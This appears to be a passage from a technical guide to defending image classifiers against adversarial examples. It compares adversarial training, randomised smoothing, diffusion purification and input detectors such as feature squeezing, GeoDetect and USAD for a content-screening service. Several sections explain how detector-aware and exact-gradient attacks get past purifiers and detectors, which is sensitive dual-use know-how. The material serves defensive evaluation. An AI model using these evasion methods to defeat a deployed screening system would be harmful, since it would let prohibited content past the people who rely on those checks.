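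Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The exact figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude, but it does suggest that better methods will matter more than larger computers.

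The 90% ceiling has a second explanation. In a small study, people disagreed with the official labels of attacked CIFAR-10 images about 10% of the time, because the perturbation had changed what the picture appeared to show. A classifier that agreed with the people on those images would count as wrong. A change within the 8-level budget can therefore be perceptible, at least when the attacker designs it against a hardened network and the picture is tiny.

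The loss of clean accuracy depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. Bunzel found that CIFAR-10 models hardened against L∞ attacks averaged 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%. Even the record holder is 5.9 points below it. Part of the 12.0-point gap comes from older network designs. When he compared each hardened model with an ordinary one of the same design, the average loss ranged from 4.0 points for CIFAR-10 under L2 to 14.0 for CIFAR-100.

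For the screening service, a 4-point loss in accuracy would mean 40,000 more mistakes a day on ordinary uploads. If the hardened classifier also stopped 60 more of the 100 daily attacks, it would make about 670 more ordinary mistakes for each additional attack it stopped. The team should calculate this ratio before it commits to retraining.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites theoretical work by Tsipras and colleagues that treats the trade-off as inherent, and work by Pang and colleagues that argues for reconciling the two aims by redefining robustness. Of the 184 models that Bunzel could match by design to ordinary counterparts, two did better than those counterparts on unaltered images, by about 0.4 points each. This is weak evidence against an inherent trade-off. One of the two was an ImageNet model, and for many ImageNet designs the ordinary counterpart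 came from the original training recipe, which later recipes have improved on.

Most recent training methods let the developer adjust the balance between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness to attacks. A popular loss called TRADES has one term for errors on the original images and another for disagreement between the predictions on the original and attacked versions. Bartoldson and colleagues gave the second term a weight of 5. A team that needs to keep mistakes on ordinary uploads low could reduce the weight and accept less robustness.

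### Perturbations outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects best against the changes that the inner search produced. Amini and colleagues trained a small network at 8 levels and attacked it at budgets up to 16. Its robust accuracy fell from 49.12% at 8 levels to 28.12% at 12 and 11.97% at 16. The MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues failed even more abruptly, shortly after the budget passed 0.3.

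Changing the distance measure causes similar trouble. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 128 brightness levels, but a network trained on changes of at most 8 levels has had no training on changes that large. The best CIFAR-10 model from Huang and colleagues, trained under L∞, had a robust accuracy of 73.68% at that L2 budget, about 14 points below the record for the category. On ImageNet, their two best models scored 56.42% and 55.53% under the L∞ attack used in training. Under an L2 budget of 2.0, the first fell to 47.64% while the second scored 55.81%.

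None of these models was trained on cropped pictures or stickers. The same loop can include them, because step 2 works with any search the team can run. For a sticker, the program would choose a random position and restrict PGD to the pixels the sticker covers. For crops, it could try several crops and keep the one with the highest loss. A team whose moderators mostly find crops should build the crop version first, then test it separately on faint noise.

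### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing leaves the classifier alone and changes how the service uses it. The service makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian: each pixel value moves by a random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In symbols, if f is the original or base classifier, the smoothed classifier is:

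g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

An adversarial perturbation is a small step in a carefully chosen direction. If the random noise is much larger than that step, the noisy copies of the attacked image cover nearly the same range of pictures as those of the original, so the model's majority vote over the copies can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how much it can change in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

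Suppose the base classifier returns label A for a noisy copy of x with probability p, where p is above ½. An attacker moves x by δ, whose L2 length is r. The defender needs to know how low the probability of A could become for noisy copies of x + δ.

1. Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction. Along the line of δ, it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. The shift makes noisy copies further along δ more likely and those further back less likely. The worst possible base classifier therefore returns A only for the copies furthest back, up to a flat boundary at right angles to δ. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, proves that no other shape loses more votes.
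3. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For the region labelled A to have probability p, the boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x.
4. After the attack, the centre is closer to the boundary by r, so the probability of A becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
5. Label A keeps its majority as long as this probability is above ½, which means that Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ must be above 0.

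Rearranging the last condition gives the certified radius:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. At worst, an attack of length 0.5 could lower the vote for A from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. The guarantee ends at a length of about 0.64, where the vote could fall to 50%.

With more than two labels, Cohen and colleagues also use the runner-up's probability, p_B, and the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). As *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains, p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A. Substituting 1 − p_A for p_B gives back the simpler σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is never larger than the radius computed with both probabilities.

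The derivation uses nothing about f except its share of votes, so it covers any deterministic or random classifier, as *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) states in its version of the theorem. That generality let smoothing certify networks that earlier proof methods could not handle. According to the survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), certifying ImageNet models had been intractable without smoothing.

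The service can't know p exactly, so it estimates p from a sample of copies and uses a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 copies return A, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius drops from 0.64 to about 0.56. If all 1,000 agree, the limit is 0.993 and the radius is 1.23. Using 10,000 copies would raise that maximum to only 1.60, so the computation needed grows quickly as the radius increases.

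### Certified accuracy and the choice of noise

Certified accuracy at radius R is the share of test images for which the smoothed classifier returns the correct label with a certified radius of at least R. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives these figures for basic smoothing on MNIST:

| Noise (σ) | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
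|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.6% | 85.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 90.2% | 70.6% | 23.8% |
| 1.0 | 77.0% | 62.4% | 42.8% | 18.6% |

With little noise, no image can have a large certified radius, however consistent the vote. With a lot of noise, the base classifier misclassifies many of the digits, and accuracy falls even at radius 0. A team has to choose the noise level σ to suit the attack sizes it wants to defend against. The figures would be considerably lower for photographs, which are harder to recognise through noise than digits.

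An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images because it was not trained on them. One remedy is to include them in its training. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.75, basic smoothing certified 69.0% of the digits, a version that added adversarial training certified 79.6%, and the best training method certified 96.9%. Another remedy, denoised smoothing, puts a noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier and treats the pair as f. With a diffusion model as the denoiser and no further training, this certified 90.2% at the same radius.

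In ImageNet experiments with a classifier that was 88.6% accurate on ordinary images, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that extra denoising steps added randomness and lowered clean accuracy. Taking a vote over five denoised versions of each noisy copy, instead of using one, raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy further. The vote made results more consistent on easy images, which increased their certified radii, but it did not help with hard ones.

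### Attacks that the certificate doesn't cover

The certificate covers only changes within a given L2 distance. Cropping a picture or adding a large sticker usually moves it far beyond any certified radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the base classifier's votes alone aren't enough to certify any larger region that contains the L2 ball.

A radius of 0.64 also covers only small changes when they are spread across a whole picture. It allows a change of 2.9 brightness levels to every value in a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, but only 0.4 levels in one of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet. The threat model of the screening service permits a change of 8 levels to every value, which is an L2 distance of 1.74 for the smaller picture. To certify that distance with σ = 0.5, the base classifier would have to be right on all but about one in 4,000 noisy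 copies. For the larger picture the distance is 12.2, and no realistic vote would be enough to certify it.

The smoothed classifier's label is guaranteed to stay the same within the radius, but it may be wrong. If the classifier wrongly allows a prohibited picture, it will also allow every version of it within the radius. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a service that certifies its model with 10,000 copies per image but then classifies each upload once to save money has no guarantee. Because p is an estimate, up to one certificate in 1,000 may also be wrong at 99.9% confidence.

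### Input purification

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches an unmodified classifier. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which smooths out fine variations in brightness. JPEG compression rounds away fine detail that people barely notice, which includes much adversarial noise. Both methods take little compute and leave ordinary pictures looking almost the same.

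Diffusion purifiers make larger changes. They first add enough Gaussian noise to the upload to mask the perturbation, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise in small steps, leaving a clean-looking picture. If they add too little noise, part of the perturbation survives because the process starts from the attacked image, as *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) points out, but too much noise destroys detail that the model then has to invent, which may produce a different picture. Some purifiers start from pure noise instead and use the upload only as a guide, but they need a gradient calculation at every step.

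*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measured how purifiers respond to small local changes and found that, despite their name, they rarely restore the original picture. They mostly weakened the change or turned it in a consistent direction. An attacker who can predict that direction can compensate for it.

### Testing the whole purification pipeline

*PurSAMERE* (2026) proposes a purifier and tests it against a non-adaptive attacker, who knows only the classifier, and an adaptive attacker, who also knows the purifier, including its random numbers.

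An adaptive attacker can use the approximation from Athalye and colleagues, which ignores the purifier when computing the gradient, against blur and JPEG compression. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that this approximation works much less well against diffusion purifiers. Diffusion purifiers substantially alter even unattacked images, so the approximate gradient no longer matches their effect.

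To compute an exact gradient, the attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that a purifier occupying 2 GB needed up to 25 GB after five steps. The purifier is also random, so the attacker must average the gradient over many runs. *NADD* (2026) used 20 runs per gradient and a purifier with 38 steps, so one step of PGD took up to 760 denoising steps.

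These computational demands explain how an influential defence came to be overrated. DiffPure, published in 2022, was one of the first diffusion purifiers, and its designers reported a robust accuracy of about 70% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. To save memory, they reconstructed the gradient by solving an equation backwards. This method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the equation solver. Lee and Kim showed in 2023 that it overestimates robustness, according to *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025). *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the estimate fell to 46.84% with full gradients averaged over the randomness. This is close to what Mądry and colleagues had achieved with adversarial training in 2017.

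*Keep It Real* (2025) tested an attack on a purifier with only nine steps, few enough to compute exact gradients. Of 64 images that the system had classified correctly, only nine (14.1%) were still classified correctly after 100 iterations of PGD. This figure is a rough estimate of the worst case, because the sample is small and the purifier's randomness sometimes causes errors without any attack. The experiment took two days on two high-end graphics processors, which helps explain why many published tests use approximations that require less computation.

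Better tools are making such tests more practical. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes an attack whose memory use does not grow with the number of denoising steps. It stores only selected points along the way and recalculates the rest when needed, which saves memory but takes more time. A purification result from before such methods is best read as an upper bound on the defence's robustness, and possibly a loose one. RobustBench can't provide a better estimate, because it excludes defences that rely on randomness when they classify an image. Huang and colleagues say it does so because adaptive attacks often break such defences and careful tests of them are demanding.

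### Choosing between the three

The figures for tested strength below come from different data and distances, so they show what each method has achieved but can't be used to rank the methods.

| | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None | Label constant within an L2 radius, with stated confidence | None |
| Cost of training | About nine times the usual cost per update, plus synthetic images | Little, if a suitable denoiser exists | None for the classifier |
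| Cost per upload | One pass through the classifier | 1,000 passes or more | Tens of denoising steps |
| Loss of clean accuracy | 4 to 14 points on average for the same design | Grows with σ | Grows with the amount of noise added |
| Tested strength | 75.28% on CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 90.2% certified on MNIST, L2 0.5 (σ = 0.5) | About 47% on CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 |

For a service with a million uploads a day, adversarial training is the best starting point against faint noise. It has held up under the most testing, and most of its extra computation happens before deployment. Smoothing every upload with 1,000 copies would take a billion classifier passes a day. Smoothing makes more sense for a few important decisions where the likely attack is a small L2 change. The team might use it for disputed pictures, where a certificate would show that a slight alteration could not have changed the result.

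Purification suits a team that can't retrain its classifier, perhaps because it bought the model from a supplier. Blur or JPEG compression takes almost no compute and will stop some careless attackers, but an adaptive attacker will probably get through. A diffusion purifier takes more compute and is worth using only if the team also has the resources to attack the complete pipeline with exact gradients, because it can't otherwise tell whether the purifier is strong.

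## Detecting adversarial noise in an input

A detector checks whether each incoming image is adversarial, without changing the classifier. This suits a team that can't retrain its model, or can't accept the extra mistakes on ordinary images that hardening causes. However, nearly all uploads to a real service are normal, so a detector's false alarms usually far outnumber its correct ones.

### Scores, thresholds and responses

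The detector gives each input x a score s(x), and the service raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that score above τ, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that do.

The team also has to decide how to respond to an alarm. Rejecting the image takes no staff time but blocks legitimate users, while sending it to a moderator is fairer but costs money. The service can also respond cautiously, for instance by keeping the image private until a slower check finishes. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, give the example of a drone that returns to base when its classifier receives a suspicious input. They add that alarms on failed attacks are also useful because they may expose an attacker who needs many attempts.

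A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every τ. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random normal one. An AUC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is no better than chance.

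A team can set the threshold τ without any adversarial examples. It scores normal uploads that it did not use to build the detector, then sets τ so that the chosen share scores above it. With 10,000 uploads and a target of 1%, τ goes just below the 100th highest score. Because of sampling error, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 1.2%. A random sample of this size would contain one adversarial example on average, too few to affect the result.

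Xu and colleagues set their thresholds this way, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. On separate test images, the rate was 3.98% for MNIST, 4.93% for CIFAR-10 and 8.33% for ImageNet. They set the ImageNet threshold using only about 450 clean images, which may be why its rate exceeded the target. A team should therefore check its threshold on separate clean images.

A detector can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at low false-alarm rates. On CIFAR-10, the same detector had an AUC of 95.74% and caught 84.53% of successful attacks at its usual threshold. When Xu and colleagues raised the threshold until only 1.28% of normal images caused alarms, it caught 61.88%. A service with heavy traffic needs an even lower false-alarm rate, and that part of the ROC curve contributes almost nothing to the AUC.

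### Why most alarms are false

A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate sounds accurate. Of the screening service's 1,000,000 daily uploads, 100 are adversarial and 999,900 are normal, so each day it would raise:

100 × 0.95 = 95 real alarms

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. If a moderator's review costs $0.50, checking them all costs $5,047 a day. That is nearly three times the $1,800 a day that the attacks themselves cost in the earlier estimate of expected loss. In general, if a share π of inputs is adversarial, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then:

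share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When attacks are rare, this share depends mostly on the ratio of f to π. For half of the alarms to be real at a 95% detection rate, the service would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,500. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with 1,000 inputs, of which 10 (1%) are adversarial. A false-alarm rate of 5% produces about 50 false alarms.

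A higher threshold can be a better choice even though it misses more attacks. The detection rates below are invented, and the savings assume that the detector catches the same share of successful attacks and that moderators recognise every adversarial image they review:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Cost of reviews | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
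| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | $5,047 | $1,710 | −$3,337 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | $540 | $1,440 | $900 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | $75 | $900 | $825 |

The middle threshold saves the most money, although more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. Rejecting flagged pictures automatically would avoid the cost of reviews, but at the lowest threshold the service would wrongly block 9,999 pictures a day. The team could also send flagged pictures to a second, slower detector before a person sees them, provided the two detectors don't make the same mistakes.

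### Training a second classifier

The most direct way to build a detector is to train a second classifier on normal and attacked images. In 2017 Metzen and colleagues attached a small detector network to an image classifier. Such a detector can work well on the attacks in its training data. But Zhou and colleagues note that developers typically tailor these detectors to a particular classifier or attack, which limits their use against unknown attacks. An attacker who knows about the detector can also search for an image that fools both networks.

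### Comparing predictions before and after a transformation

Feature squeezing relies on the fact that a small simplification of a picture should not change what the classifier sees in it. Xu and colleagues simplify, or squeeze, each image and compare the classifier's predictions before and after:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

Here g(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the labels, and the score is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities for the original input and those for the squeezed version. It runs from 0, when the probabilities don't change, to 2, when the classifier moves from certainty about one label to certainty about another. For example, the screening classifier might rate an attacked picture 98% "allowed" and 2% "prohibited", and the squeezed version 15% and 85%. The score is then 0.83 + 0.83 = 1.66. An ordinary photograph might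 go from 97% and 3% to 95% and 5%, for a score of 0.04.

Xu and colleagues used three kinds of squeezing:

- Reducing the colour depth rounds each pixel value. With 5 bits instead of 8, each colour has 32 possible levels instead of 256, so a change of two or three levels often disappears.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small block around it, which removes isolated altered pixels.
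- Non-local smoothing averages similar-looking patches from different parts of the picture.

Each works better on some attacks than on others, so the combined detector uses the highest of the three scores. It needs four passes through the classifier for each upload instead of one. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its detection rate varied greatly by attack:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
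| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| The same method repeated in small steps | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary between labels | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100% | 91.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 98.1% | 98.2% |

The table uses the targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks that aimed at the next label in the list. The detector did worst against the oldest and simplest attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because those attacks make larger changes, which squeezing doesn't remove. Since real attackers can use their full budget, the averages of about 85% understate this weakness.

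The results also depend on the assumption that the attacker does not know about the detector, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) used stronger versions of existing attacks and reached success rates near 100% in most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Reconstruction-error detectors make a similar comparison, but with a learned transformation. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If trained only on normal images, it should rebuild them more accurately than adversarial ones, so the size of the error can serve as a score. Xu and colleagues compared their method, feature squeezing, with MagNet, an autoencoder-based detector by Meng and Chen, at equal false-alarm rates. MagNet detected 95.61% of successful attacks on handwritten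 digits, against 78.75% for feature squeezing, and 50.46% on CIFAR-10 photographs, against 61.88%. The autoencoder has to learn what normal images look like, which is probably easier for digits than for photographs. MagNet also has a usable gradient throughout, so an attacker who knows its design can apply standard gradient attacks to the whole system.

### Searching for a sequence of filters

Gupta, Akhtar and Dasgupta (2020), in *Determining Sequence of Image Processing Technique (IPT) to Detect Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that never consults the classifier. It applies several filters to a picture in turn and measures how much the pixels change. A good sequence of filters affects adversarial images differently from normal ones. Four filters in sequences of up to eight steps already give 87,380 possibilities, so they used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate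 solutions by selection and recombination:

1. Give each filter a binary code. For colour photographs, 111 means sharpen, 110 blur, 011 add random noise and 000 do nothing.
2. Generate random strings of codes, each representing a sequence of filters.
3. Apply every sequence to a set of adversarial images and a set of clean ones. Subtract each filtered picture from its original to get a difference image, which shows only what the filters changed.
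4. Summarise each difference image by its histogram, the number of pixels at each brightness. Give the sequence a fitness value based on how far apart the adversarial and clean histograms are. This value combines five measures, including the gap between average histogram values.
5. Keep the fitter half of the sequences, splice pairs of them together to make new ones, flip each bit with a small probability and repeat.

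The search produces a sequence and a range of values typical of adversarial images. For the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, the best sequence after 20 rounds added random noise twice. With that sequence, the average histogram value of attacked digits was between 100 and 114. To test a new image, the detector applies the sequence, computes the difference image and checks whether this value and the other measures match those of adversarial images.

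Different attacks need different sequences because they leave different traces. Gupta and colleagues observed that the fast gradient sign method scatters speckle around an object. Smoothing that preserves edges removes much of the speckle, so the smoothed image differs greatly from the original input. The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few influential pixels, extends the object's edges, so they expected thinning the edges to expose it. Carlini-Wagner attacks thin and blur the edges, and DeepFool alters a few pixels near the border. These explanations are tentative. For JSMA on MNIST, the reported best sequence added noise three times and did no thinning.

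Gupta and colleagues reported F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real:

| Attack | Sequence found for this attack: MNIST / CIFAR-10 | Sequence found for the fast gradient sign method: MNIST / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.98 |
| JSMA | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.69 / 0.56 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.36 / 0.28 |
| DeepFool | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.41 / 0.32 |

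A sequence found for one gradient-sign attack also worked on PGD, a close relative, but failed on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. Half the pictures in each test set were adversarial, so flagging every picture would have scored 0.67. On ImageNet pictures, which the researchers shrank to save time, sequences found for particular attacks scored 0.86 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.79 for JSMA.

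F1 scores from balanced test sets are a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a service where attacks are rare. The detector with 95% detection and 1% false alarms would have an F1 score of 0.97 on a balanced set and about 0.02 on the service's uploads.

Since a defender doesn't know which attack is coming, Gupta and colleagues combined sequences into sets. One sequence gave 80% accuracy over all attacks, three gave 90% and six gave 98%. But with six, the F1 score fell to 0.90 because each added sequence caused more false alarms. The researchers also proposed choosing a set at random for each picture, and estimated that an attacker would have less than one chance in 50,000 of guessing the set. But as with random resizing, the attacker can avoid guessing by looking for a change that gets past most of the sets.

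The detector-aware test covered one sequence of blurring, pixelating and smoothing. Gupta and colleagues attacked it with the gradient approximation from Athalye and colleagues, and the F1 score fell only from 0.93 to 0.91 on MNIST and from 0.91 to 0.89 on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence of robustness. The approximation helps an attack get through a filter placed in front of a classifier, but to evade this detector, an attack also needs a loss term that makes the difference image look normal.

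Gupta and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.96 for their method and 0.77 for feature squeezing. The comparison is unfair because their method used a separate sequence for each attack, while feature squeezing used one configuration for all of them. The figures they list for feature squeezing also match the detection rates that Xu and colleagues published, which are not F1 scores.

They also discarded images that stopped fooling the classifier once saved as ordinary files, many from low-noise attacks such as DeepFool. This is reasonable for a service that receives files, but it leaves fewer examples of the faintest attacks. Gupta, Dasgupta and Akhtar (2020), in *Applicability issues of Evasion-Based Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation Techniques*, found that attacks with lower detection rates tend to be destroyed more often when the image is saved.

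### Distance and density in the model's features

A detector can also use the numbers inside the network, as the iCub robot's rejection rule did, and flag an image whose internal features lie far from those of any normal image. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, applied the idea to vision-language models such as CLIP. These models turn pictures and captions into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that a picture lies close to its own caption. GeoDetect compares a picture's embedding z with those of a random batch of clean pictures, z₁ to zₙ, using one of four scores:

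- **k-nearest-neighbour distance** is the average distance from z to its k nearest clean neighbours, (1/k) Σ rⱼ.
- **Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID)** estimates how many directions the data spreads out in around z. It equals −1 divided by the average of log(rⱼ/r_max), where r_max is the largest of the k distances. Neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5 and 1 give about 1.4, and neighbours at 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give about 9.
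- **Mahalanobis distance** is √((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)), where μ is the average clean embedding and Σ describes how clean embeddings vary. A move of 2 units counts as 0.2 in a direction where they have a standard deviation of 10, but as 4 where it is 0.5.
- **Kernel density** is the average of K(z − zⱼ), where K is a bell-shaped function that is large for nearby points. A low density is suspicious.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues give a theoretical reason why these scores should work. Clean embeddings vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest, so they lie close to a thin surface. If clean embeddings are at most α from this surface and adversarial ones are more than 3α from it, an adversarial embedding is on average further from a random clean embedding than another clean embedding is. The result depends on the attack moving embeddings that far.

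In the experiments, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, and some attacks also changed one word or word fragment of the caption. One version of CLIP classified pictures by finding the closest caption of the form "a photo of a …". All four scores reached an AUC of 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score reached an AUC of 99.65% against an attack on the image alone. When set to catch 95% of attacks, it also flagged 1.62% of normal pictures, which would mean about 16,200 false alarms a day at the screening service.

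The scores did much worse on the model ALBEF when the attack targeted its combined representation of the image and text. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 51.92% and the Mahalanobis distance 81.41%. In one test on a similar model, TCL, the nearest-neighbour AUC was 32.89%. Attacked pictures in that test usually lay closer to their clean neighbours than normal pictures did, so the theory's assumption evidently fails for this attack.

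Hasanebrahimi and colleagues then tested attacks that tried to lower the detection score while fooling the model. The attacker knew the method but not which clean pictures the detector would use for comparison. These are some of the AUCs for matching images with captions from the Flickr30k collection:

| Model and target of the attack | Nearest neighbour, standard | Nearest neighbour, detector-aware | LID, standard | LID, detector-aware |
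|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional version), image | 99.99% | 67.82% | 98.45% | 83.81% |
| CLIP (transformer version), image | 100% | 61.16% | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| ALBEF, image | 99.75% | 51.38% | 94.99% | 71.78% |
| ALBEF, combined representation | 54.84% | 49.82% | 74.26% | 89.83% |

The figures only partly support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' description of GeoDetect as robust in this setting. Across all models and both test collections, the nearest-neighbour AUC under detector-aware attack ranged from 50% to 74%. The AUC for LID ranged from 32% to 95%, so LID's robustness depends heavily on the model and the data.

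The last row also suggests a problem with the test, because the detector should never do better against the attacker who knows more. The rise from 74.26% to 89.83% probably means that the detector-aware attack was poorly optimised, although the two ALBEF tests also used reference batches of different sizes. The high LID figures are therefore best read as upper bounds.

### Statistical tests on batches

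A single image may carry too little evidence for a reliable decision. Batch tests combine the evidence from many inputs to determine whether a group of recent uploads differs from a trusted set of clean ones. USAD, the method by Zhou and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Take a reference set X of, say, 100 clean images and a batch Y of 50 recent uploads. Record the classifier's internal features for each image.
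2. Calculate a number T(X, Y) that is large when the two groups differ.
3. Mix all 150 images, deal them at random into groups of 100 and 50, and recalculate T. Repeat this R times.
4. Raise an alarm if (1 + the number of shuffles with T at least as large as the original) / (R + 1) is at most 5%.

If the batch is clean and comes from the same distribution as the reference set, shuffling makes no systematic difference. The false-alarm rate is then at most 5% per batch, and this guarantee requires no knowledge of the attack.

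Earlier batch tests mostly compared the average positions of the two groups in a feature space. Zhou and colleagues found that these tests missed attacks that changed the spread of the features but barely changed their average. USAD therefore measures two other properties.

Variance discrepancy compares the spread of the two groups. The spread V of a group is 1 minus the average similarity between its members, where similarity is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. The discrepancy is the squared difference between the two spreads, (V_X − V_Y)². If the average similarity is 0.6 among clean images and 0.75 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.25, and the discrepancy is 0.0225.

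Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures how stable the features are. USAD adds slight random noise to 200 copies of each image and records how the features vary across them. An attacked image often lies close to a boundary between labels, so its features tend to vary in unusual ways. USAD combines the two measures, giving less weight to one that fluctuates a lot on clean data and correcting for overlap between them.

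The detection rates below are for CIFAR-10 batches that consist entirely of PGD attacks with a budget of 4 brightness levels. In each detector-aware test, the attacker tried to suppress the measure named in that row:

| Measure and attacker | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, standard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Variance, detector-aware | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Covariance, standard | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
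| Covariance, detector-aware | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD, standard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD, detector-aware | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

The best earlier test in the comparison detected 75.2% of standard attacks with 10 images. Variance alone did as well as USAD against the standard attack, so those results alone gave no reason to include the covariance measure. However, an attacker could easily suppress the variance.

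Zhou and colleagues made a detector-aware version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which reduced USAD's detection rate with batches of 50 to 44.8%. A recent detector that examines images one at a time caught none of these attacks. USAD's perfect score against detector-aware PGD is therefore a poor predictor of its performance against a better attack.

In practice, most of a batch is likely to be normal. With a PGD budget of 8 levels and 10% of the batch adversarial, USAD detected 65.0% of batches of 50 and 96.1% of batches of 1,000. For batches of 1,000, detection fell to 39.6% when 5% of the batch was adversarial and to 6.7% when 1% was, hardly more than the false-alarm rate.

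Zhou and colleagues show why larger batches don't solve this. The useful sample size is nm/(n + m) for n reference images and m uploads, so it can't exceed the smaller of the two. Halving the adversarial share requires about four times the useful sample. The 96.1% result came from a useful sample of 91 with a 10% adversarial share. Matching it at the screening service's 0.01% share would require a useful sample a million times larger, about 91 million images, or three months of uploads.

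The test is more promising for a group of uploads that may be mostly adversarial, such as those from one account. But if 20,000 accounts each send 50 pictures a day, a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 1,000 innocent accounts daily. The team would need to set a much stricter threshold and measure how many attacks the test still caught.

### Tuning on the attack used for testing

Testing a detector on the same attacks its developers used to design it gives overly optimistic results. The filter sequence found for the fast gradient sign method is an example. If Gupta and colleagues had tested it only on that method and its close relatives, the lowest F1 score on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would have been 0.92 instead of 0.28.

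The problem can arise even when the threshold comes only from clean data. Xu and colleagues set theirs this way, but they tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that worked best across the same eleven attacks. For GeoDetect, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues mixed clean and attacked pictures, then fitted the detector on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The LID version trains a small classifier on this data, so its standard results show how well it recognises an attack it has already seen.

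To prevent this, the team should keep whole attack types out of development, because a random split of the data puts the same kinds of attack in both parts. For example, it could choose the detector and its settings using PGD, then test once on Carlini-Wagner attacks, stickers and crops. A large drop in the detection rate would show that the detector had learned the traces of one attack program.

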